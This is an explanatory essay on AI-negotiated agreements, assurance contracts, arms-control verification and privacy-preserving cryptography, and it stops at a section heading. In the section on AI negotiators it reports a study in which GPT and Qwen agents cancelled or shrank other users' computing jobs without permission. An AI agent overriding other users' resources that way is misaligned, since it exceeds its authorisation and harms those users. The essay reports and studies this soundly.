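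A smart contract is a program that holds and pays out money automatically, usually on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, by Marro, describes an ARIA-funded project in which AI agents that did not trust each other negotiated agreements and then wrote them as smart contracts. Marro thinks nobody can undermine the enforcement such contracts provide. This is plausible when the whole deal takes place on the blockchain. But a program cannot directly check events elsewhere, such as whether a factory ran its night shift, so it has to rely on a sensor or a witness, and someone could tamper with either.

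When people dispute the facts, somebody has to judge them. If arbitration costs £1,000, a builder will not use it to recover £300, and a customer who knows this can safely refuse to pay. An AI arbitrator that charged £5 would make the promise to pay much more credible. It could confirm with both parties what the contract means, collect messages and records, hear each side and release the money from escrow. Either side could appeal to a human for a higher fee. Current AI models can do simple versions of this. Conflicting evidence about events in the physical world is harder to judge, and both sides would need good reason to believe that the arbitrator was neutral. Courts would also have to recognise its decisions unless the money was already in escrow.

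Other contracts address the fear that too few people will contribute. In an assurance contract, people pledge money to a project but pay only if the pledges reach a target. Crowdfunding sites work this way. Nobody risks paying for a project that misses its target, but people who expect it to miss have no reason to pledge, and if enough of them don't, the drive fails. To give them a reason, Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, proposed that the organiser pay a bonus to everyone who pledged if the drive fails.

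Suppose a public good costs £100 and is worth £12 to each of ten people. The organiser asks each of them to pledge £10 and will go ahead only if all ten do. If anyone doesn't, those who pledged get their £10 back plus £1. The table shows one person's net gain.

| | All nine others pledge | At least one other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges, with a refund only | £2 | £0 |
| Pledges, with a refund and a £1 bonus | £2 | £1 |
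| Does not pledge | £0 | £0 |

With the bonus, each person does better by pledging, whatever the others do. All ten therefore pledge, the project goes ahead and the organiser never pays a bonus. The organiser would also make a £5 profit by asking for £10.50 each. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) reports that an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas found that these contracts increase the provision of public goods.

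The result depends on knowing what the good is worth to each person. If each of the ten has a 5% chance of not valuing it enough to pledge, the chance that all ten pledge is about 60%, and the organiser pays an average of about £3.50 in bonuses per drive. If the good needs 100 such people, the chance of success falls to 0.6%. The organiser could require fewer pledges than there are people, but this brings back the free rider problem. If eleven people want the good and only ten have to pay, someone who expects the ten others to pledge gains £12 by staying out and only £2 by pledging.

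*Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* concludes that these contracts therefore cannot raise very large sums under most realistic conditions, though advanced AI might help by predicting what people value. The bonus is itself a promise, so the organiser has to make it credible. In the example, putting £9 in escrow would be enough, since at most nine people can pledge to a drive that fails.

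### How AI negotiators have performed

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested delegates in a simple bargaining game. They had 243 people play in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Each person played one game with an AI adviser that suggested moves, one with a coach that commented on the player's own ideas, and one with a delegate that could act alone. Players decided at every turn whether to use the AI.

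Only access to the delegate significantly increased the group's total gains. Players who did not use the delegate but whose partners did also gained 21.6% more, because it proposed better trades for everyone. All three kinds of help used the same AI model, but people often changed or ignored the adviser's and coach's suggestions. Even so, 44% of players preferred the adviser and only 19% the delegate. The game favoured delegates in one respect, because the researchers had assigned a value to every chip, so there was no risk of misunderstanding what a player wanted.

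In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic ran a market where AI agents traded its employees' real possessions. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then bargained for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But the interviews took less than ten minutes, and one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

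Both experiments were about trades between individuals. Agents have done worse when a whole group has to share something. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a team of AI agents, each serving one user, with a single coordinator that served all of them. In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers competed to get corrections into a shared project before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table shows how well groups did with two Claude models. The clinic figures are the share of cases in which the urgent patient got a timely appointment and the clinic rebooked the patient who had to move. The other figures are percentages of the best possible result.

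| | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Programming deadline | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

The separate agents in the table could message each other, but this did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents did better without messages. Large teams often failed because most of their members did nothing. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission, but Opus 5 agents never did. Groups usually got more valuable work done in runs where agents interfered in this way, though at the expense of the users whose jobs were cancelled or shrunk.

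In a fourth setting, groups placed a joint food order or booked a trip, and one user made a special request. A coordinator honoured it about twice as often as a team did. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before the message reached it. When Paliskara and colleagues reran Opus 5's failed attempts with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule. In the clinic, telling agents to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's.

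These results are strong evidence that separate delegates do not coordinate well by default. They are weaker evidence against Krier's proposal, because the agents that shared the computing budget had no way to pay each other for giving up a place. Using a coordinator also requires everyone to trust it with their requests, and rival companies or governments might not. The success of simple rules suggests that the system in which delegates meet may matter as much as the delegates.

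### Who gains from cheap bargaining

Better delegates could let some people take advantage of others. Anthropic tested this in parallel versions of its market by secretly giving some participants a weaker model, Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

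The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice, and rated their deals as almost exactly as fair as the others did. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one run and Opus in another, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so users apparently could not make up for a weak model that way.

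Krier expects competition to protect users because they will abandon delegates that serve them badly, but they can do this only if they can tell when they are being served badly. Independent tests that run different delegates through the same negotiation would help users see what they are losing. Krier also suggests that governments give poorer people vouchers for a delegate, much as they provide public defenders. A voucher for a weak model might not help much, since everyone in Anthropic's market had a free delegate and those with Haiku still got worse prices. Shahidi and colleagues point out that software is cheap to copy and that extra computing power probably brings diminishing returns, both of which should narrow the gap between weak and strong delegates.

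A deeper source of inequality is who holds the rights at the start. In the noise example, the factory could be free to make noise, or the residents could have a right to quiet.

| | Bargaining costs £5 a head | Bargaining costs 10p a head |
|---|---|---|
| Factory may make noise | Noise continues | Quiet, and residents pay the factory at least £500 |
| Residents have a right to quiet | Quiet, and nobody pays | Quiet, and nobody pays |

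When bargaining is expensive, whether there is noise depends on who holds the right at the start. Cheap bargaining leads to quiet whoever starts with the right, but the residents are at least £500 better off if they do.

Who holds the right can affect the outcome even if bargaining costs nothing. Suppose the residents are poor and can spare only £4 each. If the factory holds the right, they can raise £400, which is not enough to stop the noise. If the residents hold the right, they can refuse to sell it for less than £8 each, which is more than the factory will pay. Krier accepts that bargaining cannot settle who should start with which rights, and leaves this to courts and democratic politics. For decisions such as the character of a neighbourhood, Krier would have delegates vote with equal weight instead of bidding. A society would then have to decide which questions to settle by voting,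 and wealthy people would have an interest in keeping that list short. Rights also affect who can demand payment for not causing harm, which could reward extortion.

### Bargaining arms races

Making bargaining easier may also lead to more of it than anyone wants. When AI can write a tailored cover letter in seconds, each job seeker gains by applying for more jobs, but employers then have to read far more applications and find it harder to choose well. A reader of Krier's essay objected that some transaction costs are useful because the effort of applying shows how much a person wants the job.

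Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by deliberately bringing back some of the friction, for example by charging for each post. A fee of £2 per job application would cost someone £10 to apply for five jobs and £1,000 to apply for 500. Unlike the hours people used to spend writing letters, the money would not be wasted, because someone else could use it. But whether someone pays a fee depends on their wealth as well as their interest, and fees would be hardest on people without a job.

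Delegates can also compete over how to divide the gains from a deal. Any payment between £500 and £800 would persuade the factory to stop and still suit the residents, so each side could gain up to £300 from a better negotiator. If both spend an extra £100 on computing power and neither gets an advantage, their combined net gain falls from £290 to £90. Shahidi and colleagues note that people usually want to finish negotiating because their time is scarce, whereas a software agent can keep many negotiations open for months. In Fearon's model of treaties, more patient parties had more reason to hold out for better terms, so software delegates might reach some agreements later than people would.

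Competition also makes it hard to know which delegate to trust. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament between different software negotiators. One, trained only on one-to-one negotiations, found far fewer trading partners once rivals were competing for the same scarce demand. Another version, trained against rivals, avoided this problem but failed because the tournament data did not match its training data. A test against a single opponent would not have revealed either weakness, so anyone choosing a delegate should want to see how it performs in a crowded market.

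## When monitoring makes agreements possible and when it blocks them

Rival states can rarely find anyone to hold a deposit in escrow, so each needs a way to tell whether the other is keeping its promises. Letting inspectors in can show that a state is complying, but it may also reveal secrets that weaken that state. This problem is called the transparency–security trade-off. For example, inspectors who check a military base for banned missiles also learn its layout and weak points, which would help their own country attack it.

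Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off is the main obstacle to limiting weapons by agreement. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. As in Fearon's puzzle about war, rivals could save some of this by agreeing on the settlement their arms race would have led to, without arming first. Fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why they don't, because a state that wanted to prove that it was complying could open every site to inspectors.

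### A deal without inspections

The model has two states, A and B. B can build a new weapon, and A wants to prevent this. In each period, A either makes B an offer on whatever they are disputing or takes an action that uses up resources, such as attacking B or building up its own forces. B chooses whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it can then invest secretly in the weapon. Each investment has a small chance of succeeding. If one succeeds, A finds out immediately and has to offer B better terms from then on.

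A may also detect an investment that has not yet succeeded. A has its own spies, satellites and intercepted messages, but it gets inspections or reports only if B is open.

In a deal, B promises not to arm and A offers it better terms, which A withdraws if it catches B cheating. A deal in which B stays closed is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V].

- δ is the value of a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now.
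- λ is the chance that one period's investment produces the weapon.
- τ is the chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus, or how much better off the two states are in total with a deal than without one.
- k is what one period's investment costs B.
- W is B's payoff once it has the weapon.
- V is B's payoff if the deal collapses before B has the weapon.

The right side is B's temptation to cheat, and the left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating. A can offer B up to the whole surplus as a reward for complying, and B loses that reward if it gets the weapon or gets caught.

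Coe and Vaynman derive the payoffs from the rest of the model, but the condition is easier to understand if we treat them as given. Suppose δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, S = 2, k = 0.1 and W − V = 6. The temptation is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.47. The expected loss is 1.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), which reaches 0.47 when τ is about 0.16. A therefore needs only about a 16% chance of detecting cheating in each period.

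This is enough because B usually needs several attempts to get the weapon. If B cheated in every period until it succeeded or got caught, it would succeed about 40% of the time and gain 4 (the 6 from arming, less the surplus of 2 that it gives up). It would get caught the other 60% of the time and lose 2. The average loss of 1.2 and the roughly 0.4 used on arming cancel out the average gain of 1.6.

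| Change to the example | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|
| No change | 16% |
| Investments succeed twice as often (λ = 0.2) | 43% |
| The surplus is half as large (S = 1) | 44% |
| The weapon is worth twice as much (W − V = 12) | 50% |

A country with skilled nuclear engineers needs closer monitoring than one without them. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few secret extra bombs matter less when a country already has a hundred.

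### When inspections change the balance of power

If A's own intelligence is too weak to deter cheating, B can open itself to inspections. Coe and Vaynman prove that some level of inspection always makes a deal possible, however tempting the weapon, if the inspections reveal nothing of military use. B would arm anyway without a deal, so A loses nothing by agreeing to one if perfect monitoring would reveal a violation at once. The proof assumes that the model's time periods are short, so a single secret investment is unlikely to succeed.

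Inspections usually reveal something useful, so the deal must also give each side at least as much as it could get by breaking it. A could use what it has learned to attack B or win an arms race, and B could expel the inspectors and start arming. If the minimum A would accept and the minimum B would accept add up to more than there is to divide, no terms can satisfy both sides.

Let m be the amount by which inspections raise A's payoff from a conflict above what A would get without a deal. The second requirement then becomes

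m ≤ S − λ[W − V] + k/δ.

With the original values, the right side is about 1.5. Suppose A's own intelligence gives it a 5% chance of detecting cheating. Full inspections would raise that chance to 30%, but would also give A a military advantage worth 2, at B's expense.

| Inspections | Detection chance | A's advantage (m) | Detection chance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0 | 16% | B would cheat |
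| Half | 17.5% | 1 | 22% | B would cheat |
| Full | 30% | 2 | 27% | No terms satisfy both sides |
| Full, but revealing half as much | 30% | 1 | 22% | The deal holds |

When A's advantage is larger, A demands more of the surplus, which leaves less to reward B, so deterring B takes a higher chance of detection. No level of inspection between half and full works either, because deterring B takes at least 82% of the full level, but anything above 75% gives A too large an advantage. Cryptographic verification methods aim for the last row, where inspectors learn just as much about compliance but less about everything else.

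In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman point out that when there is no deal, a state in their model stays closed to inspectors even though its rival already knows it is arming. It stays closed to avoid weakening itself, not to hide the arming, so a refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of guilt.

### Iraq after 1991

The United States imposed sanctions on Iraq, bombed it and invaded in 2003, largely to end its pursuit of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Both countries would have been better off if Iraq had disarmed and let inspectors confirm it.

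American intelligence could not have confirmed this alone. Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme and parts of its nuclear programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Inspectors therefore needed to search Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which was in charge of hiding the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office also protected him from assassination. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

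Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq obstructed few inspections except at sites that were sensitive for this reason. Senior American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

The recordings are good evidence that the trade-off influenced Iraq's decisions. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that without it the war would not have happened, which is harder to establish. Since Iraq planned to restart its programmes, inspections would have needed to be permanent. They argue that permanent inspections were feasible, because American-led investigators established the facts at modest cost after the invasion. But those investigators worked in an occupied country whose government had already fallen.

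### Warships between the world wars

The great powers agreed to limit large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, but never managed to limit armies or air forces. Neither treaty provided for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and Britain's Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of any new one. Spies could miss a ship slightly over the weight limit, but such small violations hardly mattered.

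Armies and air forces were much harder to check from outside. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could rapidly expand its army. Inspectors could have monitored limits on both, as they had in Germany after the First World War. France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused them because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Britain had guaranteed France's security under the Treaty of Locarno, and inspectors would have shown the French how little the guarantee was worth. The United States similarly worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

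Coe and Vaynman found little support in the negotiation records for another possible explanation, that governments wanted to ban offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Each country tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive. The naval treaties held back spending on large warships for over a decade, until Germany and Japan abandoned the limits. The treaties did not stop countries from spending more on other weapons or prevent another world war.

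### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1958. Explosions in the atmosphere are relatively easy to detect, but on the seismographs of the time an underground test could look like an earthquake. In 1958 a conference of experts estimated that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests of five kilotons or more, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The experts left open who would staff the posts and how to decide when a site needed an inspection (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

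In 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three inspections a year, while the United States wanted 20, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer the next year, saying that the West only wanted to send in spies, but later offered two or three. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how to carry them out.

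The American figure of 20 inspections a year came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 tremors a year. If inspectors chose tremors at random, seven inspections would give them a 7% chance of investigating a single secret test, and three would give them a 3% chance. If the Soviet Union held five secret tests in a year, the chance of investigating at least one would be about 31% with seven inspections and 14% with three. Inspectors could do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. But no calculation could show how much risk was acceptable, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both seven and three as political judgements.

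In April 1963, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the difference over the number "should not be impossible to resolve". They mentioned a possible compromise in which one quota would cover several years (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). But the order of negotiation was also an obstacle, because Khrushchev wanted to agree on the number before the details, and Kennedy and Macmillan wanted to settle most of the details first.

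In July, Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of two or three inspections, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* records. The three countries then agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, because this ban required no inspections. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but underground tests became routine. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have "discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He also had some reason to suspect American motives, since President Eisenhower had seen inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society.

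Later treaties depended on better seismology. In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Under the treaty (text reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library), each side uses its own "national technical means", such as seismographs and satellites, to check compliance. Explosions near this limit were easy to locate and identify, but their exact size was hard to estimate, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). In 1988 the two countries measured explosions at each other's test sites in Nevada and Kazakhstan. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these experiments with leading to the treaty's ratification in 1990.

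In 1996, negotiators finally produced a treaty banning all nuclear tests. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the treaty's seismic network can detect ordinary underground explosions well below one kiloton anywhere in the world with 90% confidence. A country could try to muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America, the explosion would still have to be below one kiloton to keep the chance of detection to 10%.

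The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2019) reports that doubts about detecting small or concealed tests contributed to the US decision in 1999 not to ratify the treaty. Monitoring has improved considerably since then, but the United States still has not ratified it, so those doubts were probably not the only obstacle.

### Satellites and missile factories

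In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and American officials privately admitted that they did not want Soviet inspectors in American factories either. But by 1972 the two sides had agreed to limit missile launchers in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman credit the agreement to spy satellites, which could count silos and submarines. The satellites could not reliably count missiles, so the negotiators limited launchers instead.

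In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) put more weight on a change in the rockets. American satellites had identified the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for space flights and missiles, so the pictures did not show which were which. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos, while larger space rockets took off from well-known launch centres. A 1971 American intelligence estimate describes these differences, which supports their account. The two explanations are compatible, since the United States needed both to see the rockets and to tell missiles from space rockets.

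Satellites were less useful for monitoring intermediate-range missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night. In the early 1980s, the United States therefore proposed inspections anywhere at any time. Its officials came to regret the proposal when they realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in America. Critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory.

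One Soviet factory posed a particular problem because it made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had the same first stage but second stages of different sizes. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner that could measure the second stage as a missile left the factory, without anyone opening its container. The scans showed whether the missile was an SS-20 but little else about it. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it, and the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. Both sides remained wary, and the Soviets later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

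Inspections can also avoid the most sensitive sites. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman argue that critics were wrong to reject the deal for this reason alone, because Iran might have refused better access and imperfect monitoring can still deter cheating.

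A neutral organisation could in principle see everything and report only whether a state is complying. But both sides would have to trust it to report violations and to keep spies out, and the UN's inspectors in Iraq apparently failed to keep spies out.

The arms races in the three settings that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This does not mean that the trade-off caused all that spending. They chose settings that differed widely rather than a random sample, and rivals may have had other reasons to keep arming. Still, the theory explains both why some talks failed and why warships, launchers and one class of missile were exceptions.

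### Telling weapons from civilian technology

Vaynman and Volpe looked for a pattern across 29 cases drawn from 24 military technologies, counting a technology again if its characteristics changed. They asked how easy it is to distinguish each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which affects how much monitoring a deal needs. They also asked how widely armed forces and the economy use it, because inspectors are likely to learn more secrets when a technology is widely used.

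| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Best prospects (2 cases), such as long-range missiles from 1970 | Modest prospects (16 cases), such as warships and aircraft |
| Hard to distinguish | Modest prospects (6 cases), such as nuclear and chemical technology | Worst prospects (5 cases), such as drones and cyber weapons |

Nuclear technology shows that an agreement can work even when civilian and military activities look alike. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons had to accept inspections. West Germany worried that inspections would expose its nuclear industry to Soviet espionage. But an inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, and West German officials also saw an advantage in proving that their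 country was not building a bomb.

Arms control in space became harder as satellites became more useful. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections, because American officials believed they could recognise such weapons. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle to count as an anti-satellite weapon, and the United States could not easily prove that it wasn't one. Inspections might have helped, but American officials considered them too risky because satellites had become so important to the armed forces. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

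Only one of the five cases with the worst prospects produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing system of inspections. The pattern fits the theory, though most categories contain few cases and the researchers had to judge where each case belongs. In some cases, countries had little interest in a deal anyway.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to join the worst category for agreements, and suggest limiting how countries use such technologies instead of which countries have them. Violations would then be easier to see, but only after the harm had begun. Their pessimism applies mainly to inspecting AI software, but monitoring the chips that run it may be more practical.

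### Better analysis reveals more of everything

New sensors and software can ease the trade-off by letting a monitor learn more from less access, but Daley argues that they can also make it worse. Software that detects a violation in harmless-looking data can also find secrets there. For example, records of when a computing centre is busy might reveal how often its owner starts new projects and how reliable its equipment is. A state also has to consider what a rival could later extract from stored records with better software.

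In the worked example, half inspections gave A a 17.5% chance of detecting cheating and an advantage of 1, and B would have cheated. Better analysis would make a deal possible if it raised these to 30% and 1.4, but not if it raised them to 30% and 2. It could also break a deal that already works. The carefully designed inspections in the table, with a 30% chance of detection and an advantage of 1, would fail if new software raised the advantage to 2, however good detection became. Daley does not measure which effect is larger in practice, and it probably differs between kinds of data.

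Daley also describes a political feedback loop. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. In the other country, opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand stricter checks, which makes the first state more afraid of espionage. This happened with underground tests, when critics of a ban emphasised the assumptions that made it seem easiest to muffle an explosion in a cavity. The technique could work, but it was hard to carry out without leaving other evidence.

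Daley proposes slowing this loop by designing monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and by letting the inspected state check what a system collected and kept. The two sides could also test the equipment together before they negotiate, so that they at least agree on what it can detect. A group of scientists did this for two decades before the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which included some of their ideas. Daley thinks an agreement on AI would need much faster testing cycles.

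None of this helps unless both parties want a deal. Daley notes that a country that expects lasting dominance from a lead in AI may have no reason to accept monitoring that warns its rivals. Similarly, in Coe and Vaynman's condition, better monitoring raises τ but does not increase the surplus S. With the example's other values, if S is below about 0.5, B will cheat even when A is certain to detect it.

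Coe and Vaynman are more optimistic about finding a deal that benefits both sides. Arming and fighting are expensive, so if a country gives up an advantage, its rival can share the savings with it. This works for a dispute over territory or trade, where one side can offer the other better terms. It is less plausible when the leading country expects to dominate everyone else, because its rivals may have nothing to offer that is worth as much.

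## Proving compliance without revealing secrets

Structured transparency can ease the trade-off between transparency and security by arranging the flow of information so that people get answers to agreed questions and learn nothing else. For example, a secret ballot shows who won without showing how anyone voted. Similarly, a sniffer dog can check a bag for explosives without anyone looking inside.

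### Four problems and a worked example

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes copying, bundling and oversight as the main obstacles to sharing information safely. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) adds editing to that list.

- Copying: once someone has a copy of a record, its owner has little control over what they do with it.
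- Bundling: a useful fact often comes attached to others. A driver's licence shows a barman your address as well as your age, but a date of birth cut out of the card would prove nothing.
- Editing: the owner of a record can change it before handing it over.
- Overseeing the overseer: a trusted third party could deal with copying, bundling and editing, but it would then know everyone's secrets, and someone would have to watch it.

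Suppose a treaty lets a country make 700 tonnes of a chemical a year, and three rival companies there make 120, 340 and 200 tonnes. Inspectors need to know whether the total is within the limit. The companies' records would show this, but also their customers, prices and recipes. Structured transparency breaks the problem into five parts:

1. Input privacy means that people can process information without being able to read it. Here, the inspectors get their answer without seeing any company's records.
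2. Output privacy means that nobody can work backwards from the answer to the records. If the inspectors announced a total of 660 tonnes, the companies that made 120 and 340 could pool their figures and work out that their rival made 200. Announcing only that the total is within the limit gives away much less.
3. Input verification shows that the information comes from a source people trust. Sealed meters in the factories could add a digital signature to each reading, so that nobody could change it unnoticed.
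4. Output verification shows that someone did the calculation correctly. The inspectors get proof that the answer came from the signed readings and the agreed formula.
5. Flow governance settles who can change the rules. The software might accept a new question only if the country, the inspectors and a neutral state all enter their keys.

Rivals under a treaty usually need all five of these, but other cases need only a few. Trask and colleagues think a system for analysing household electricity use could do without verification, because nobody involved would gain from falsifying the data.

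Even yes-or-no answers can reveal the exact total if an inspector can keep changing the limit in the question. About ten answers are enough to find it among a thousand possibilities. One defence, called differential privacy, is to add a little random noise to each answer. If the limit is 700 tonnes, the noise does no harm when the total is 660, but it could give the wrong verdict when the total is 699.

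Another defence is to limit how many questions someone can ask. The engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed the term "structured transparency", suggests this and several other controls in *Security without Dystopia*. A system can reject certain kinds of question, open records only for a set period, or require keys from several people for a sensitive search. Arms control agreements already set similar limits, such as how often inspectors can visit missile sites and which cameras surveillance aircraft can carry.

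Drexler applies these controls to domestic security. An AI system inside a sealed computer network would search detailed data for signs of threats such as a planned bioterrorist attack, but could report only specific threats. Human investigators could ask a limited number of questions about a particular case, and would need substantial evidence to ask more. Drexler thinks this could detect threats while ruling out mass surveillance. That depends on the controls staying in place, because a government that removed them would have access to all the data already collected.

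### How the tools work

A company can make a cryptographic commitment to its records by running them through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, and giving the fingerprint to the inspectors. Changing a single digit in the records would change the fingerprint completely, so the company can't alter them later without getting caught. If the file contained only a number between 0 and 1,000, an inspector could fingerprint all 1,001 possibilities and see which one matched. To prevent this, the company adds a long random number to the file before hashing it. Commitments are secure only if nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint or work back from a fingerprint to the file.

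A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, gives an example of Alice proving to Bob that she knows the two prime factors of a large number. The version below uses 77, which is far too small to be secure. Each calculation is followed by dividing by 77 and keeping only the remainder. When the number is hundreds of digits long, finding square roots in this arithmetic is easy for someone who knows the factors and extremely hard for anyone else.

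1. Bob picks 10, squares it and gets 23 (the remainder of 100). He sends Alice the 23.
2. Alice uses the factors to find a square root of 23. There are four, and she happens to find 45. She then picks a secret random number, 5, and sends Bob 25 (5 squared) and 36 (the remainder of 23 × 25).
3. Bob checks that 36 really is the remainder of 23 × 25, and asks for the square root of one of Alice's two numbers.
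4. Alice answers 5 if he chose 25, or 71 (the remainder of 5 × 45) if he chose 36. Bob squares her answer to check it.

An impostor could prepare for either question but not both, so Bob has a 50% chance of catching them in each round. After 20 rounds, the impostor's chance of going undetected is about one in a million. Bob learns nothing useful from a single answer, because Alice's random number disguises it. If she answered both questions in the same round, he could work out her root, 45, from the 5 and the 71. Subtracting his own root, 10, gives 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, so he would have her secret.

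Programmers can turn any calculation into a proof of this kind. The chemical companies could prove that the records behind their fingerprints satisfy a rule, without showing the records. In 2015, Marleau and colleagues estimated that the square-root exchange would take a few seconds, but that proving knowledge of a file with a particular fingerprint could take hours or days. Modern proof systems can do the second task in seconds, though proving a calculation still takes far more computing than running it.

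Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate something together without showing each other their figures. In the simplest version, each of three companies splits its output figure into three random-looking shares, and the last three digits of the shares' sum give the true figure. Each company keeps one share and sends one to each rival.

| | Share for company A | Share for company B | Share for company C | True output |
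|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 517 | 905 | 698 | 120 |
| From B | 288 | 431 | 621 | 340 |
| From C | 764 | 59 | 377 | 200 |
| Sum, without thousands | 569 | 395 | 696 | 660 |

Each company adds up the shares it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to 660, the correct total, and no company has seen another's output. Revealing only whether the total is below 700 takes a more elaborate procedure with many more messages. The method assumes that not too many participants collude, and the simple version also assumes that everyone follows the steps. Bluemke and colleagues compare it with homomorphic encryption, which lets one computer do calculations on data it cannot read. Homomorphic encryption needs fewer messages but much more computation, even for fairly simple tasks.

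Trusted hardware is usually the fastest option. It uses a chip that keeps data encrypted except in a protected area, where it runs an ordinary program at close to normal speed. The chip also signs a certificate containing the program's fingerprint, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Before anyone sends data, the companies and the inspectors can check that this fingerprint matches the program they agreed on. But they have to trust the manufacturer, and anyone who extracts the key from a chip can forge its certificates.

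### The zero-knowledge warhead test

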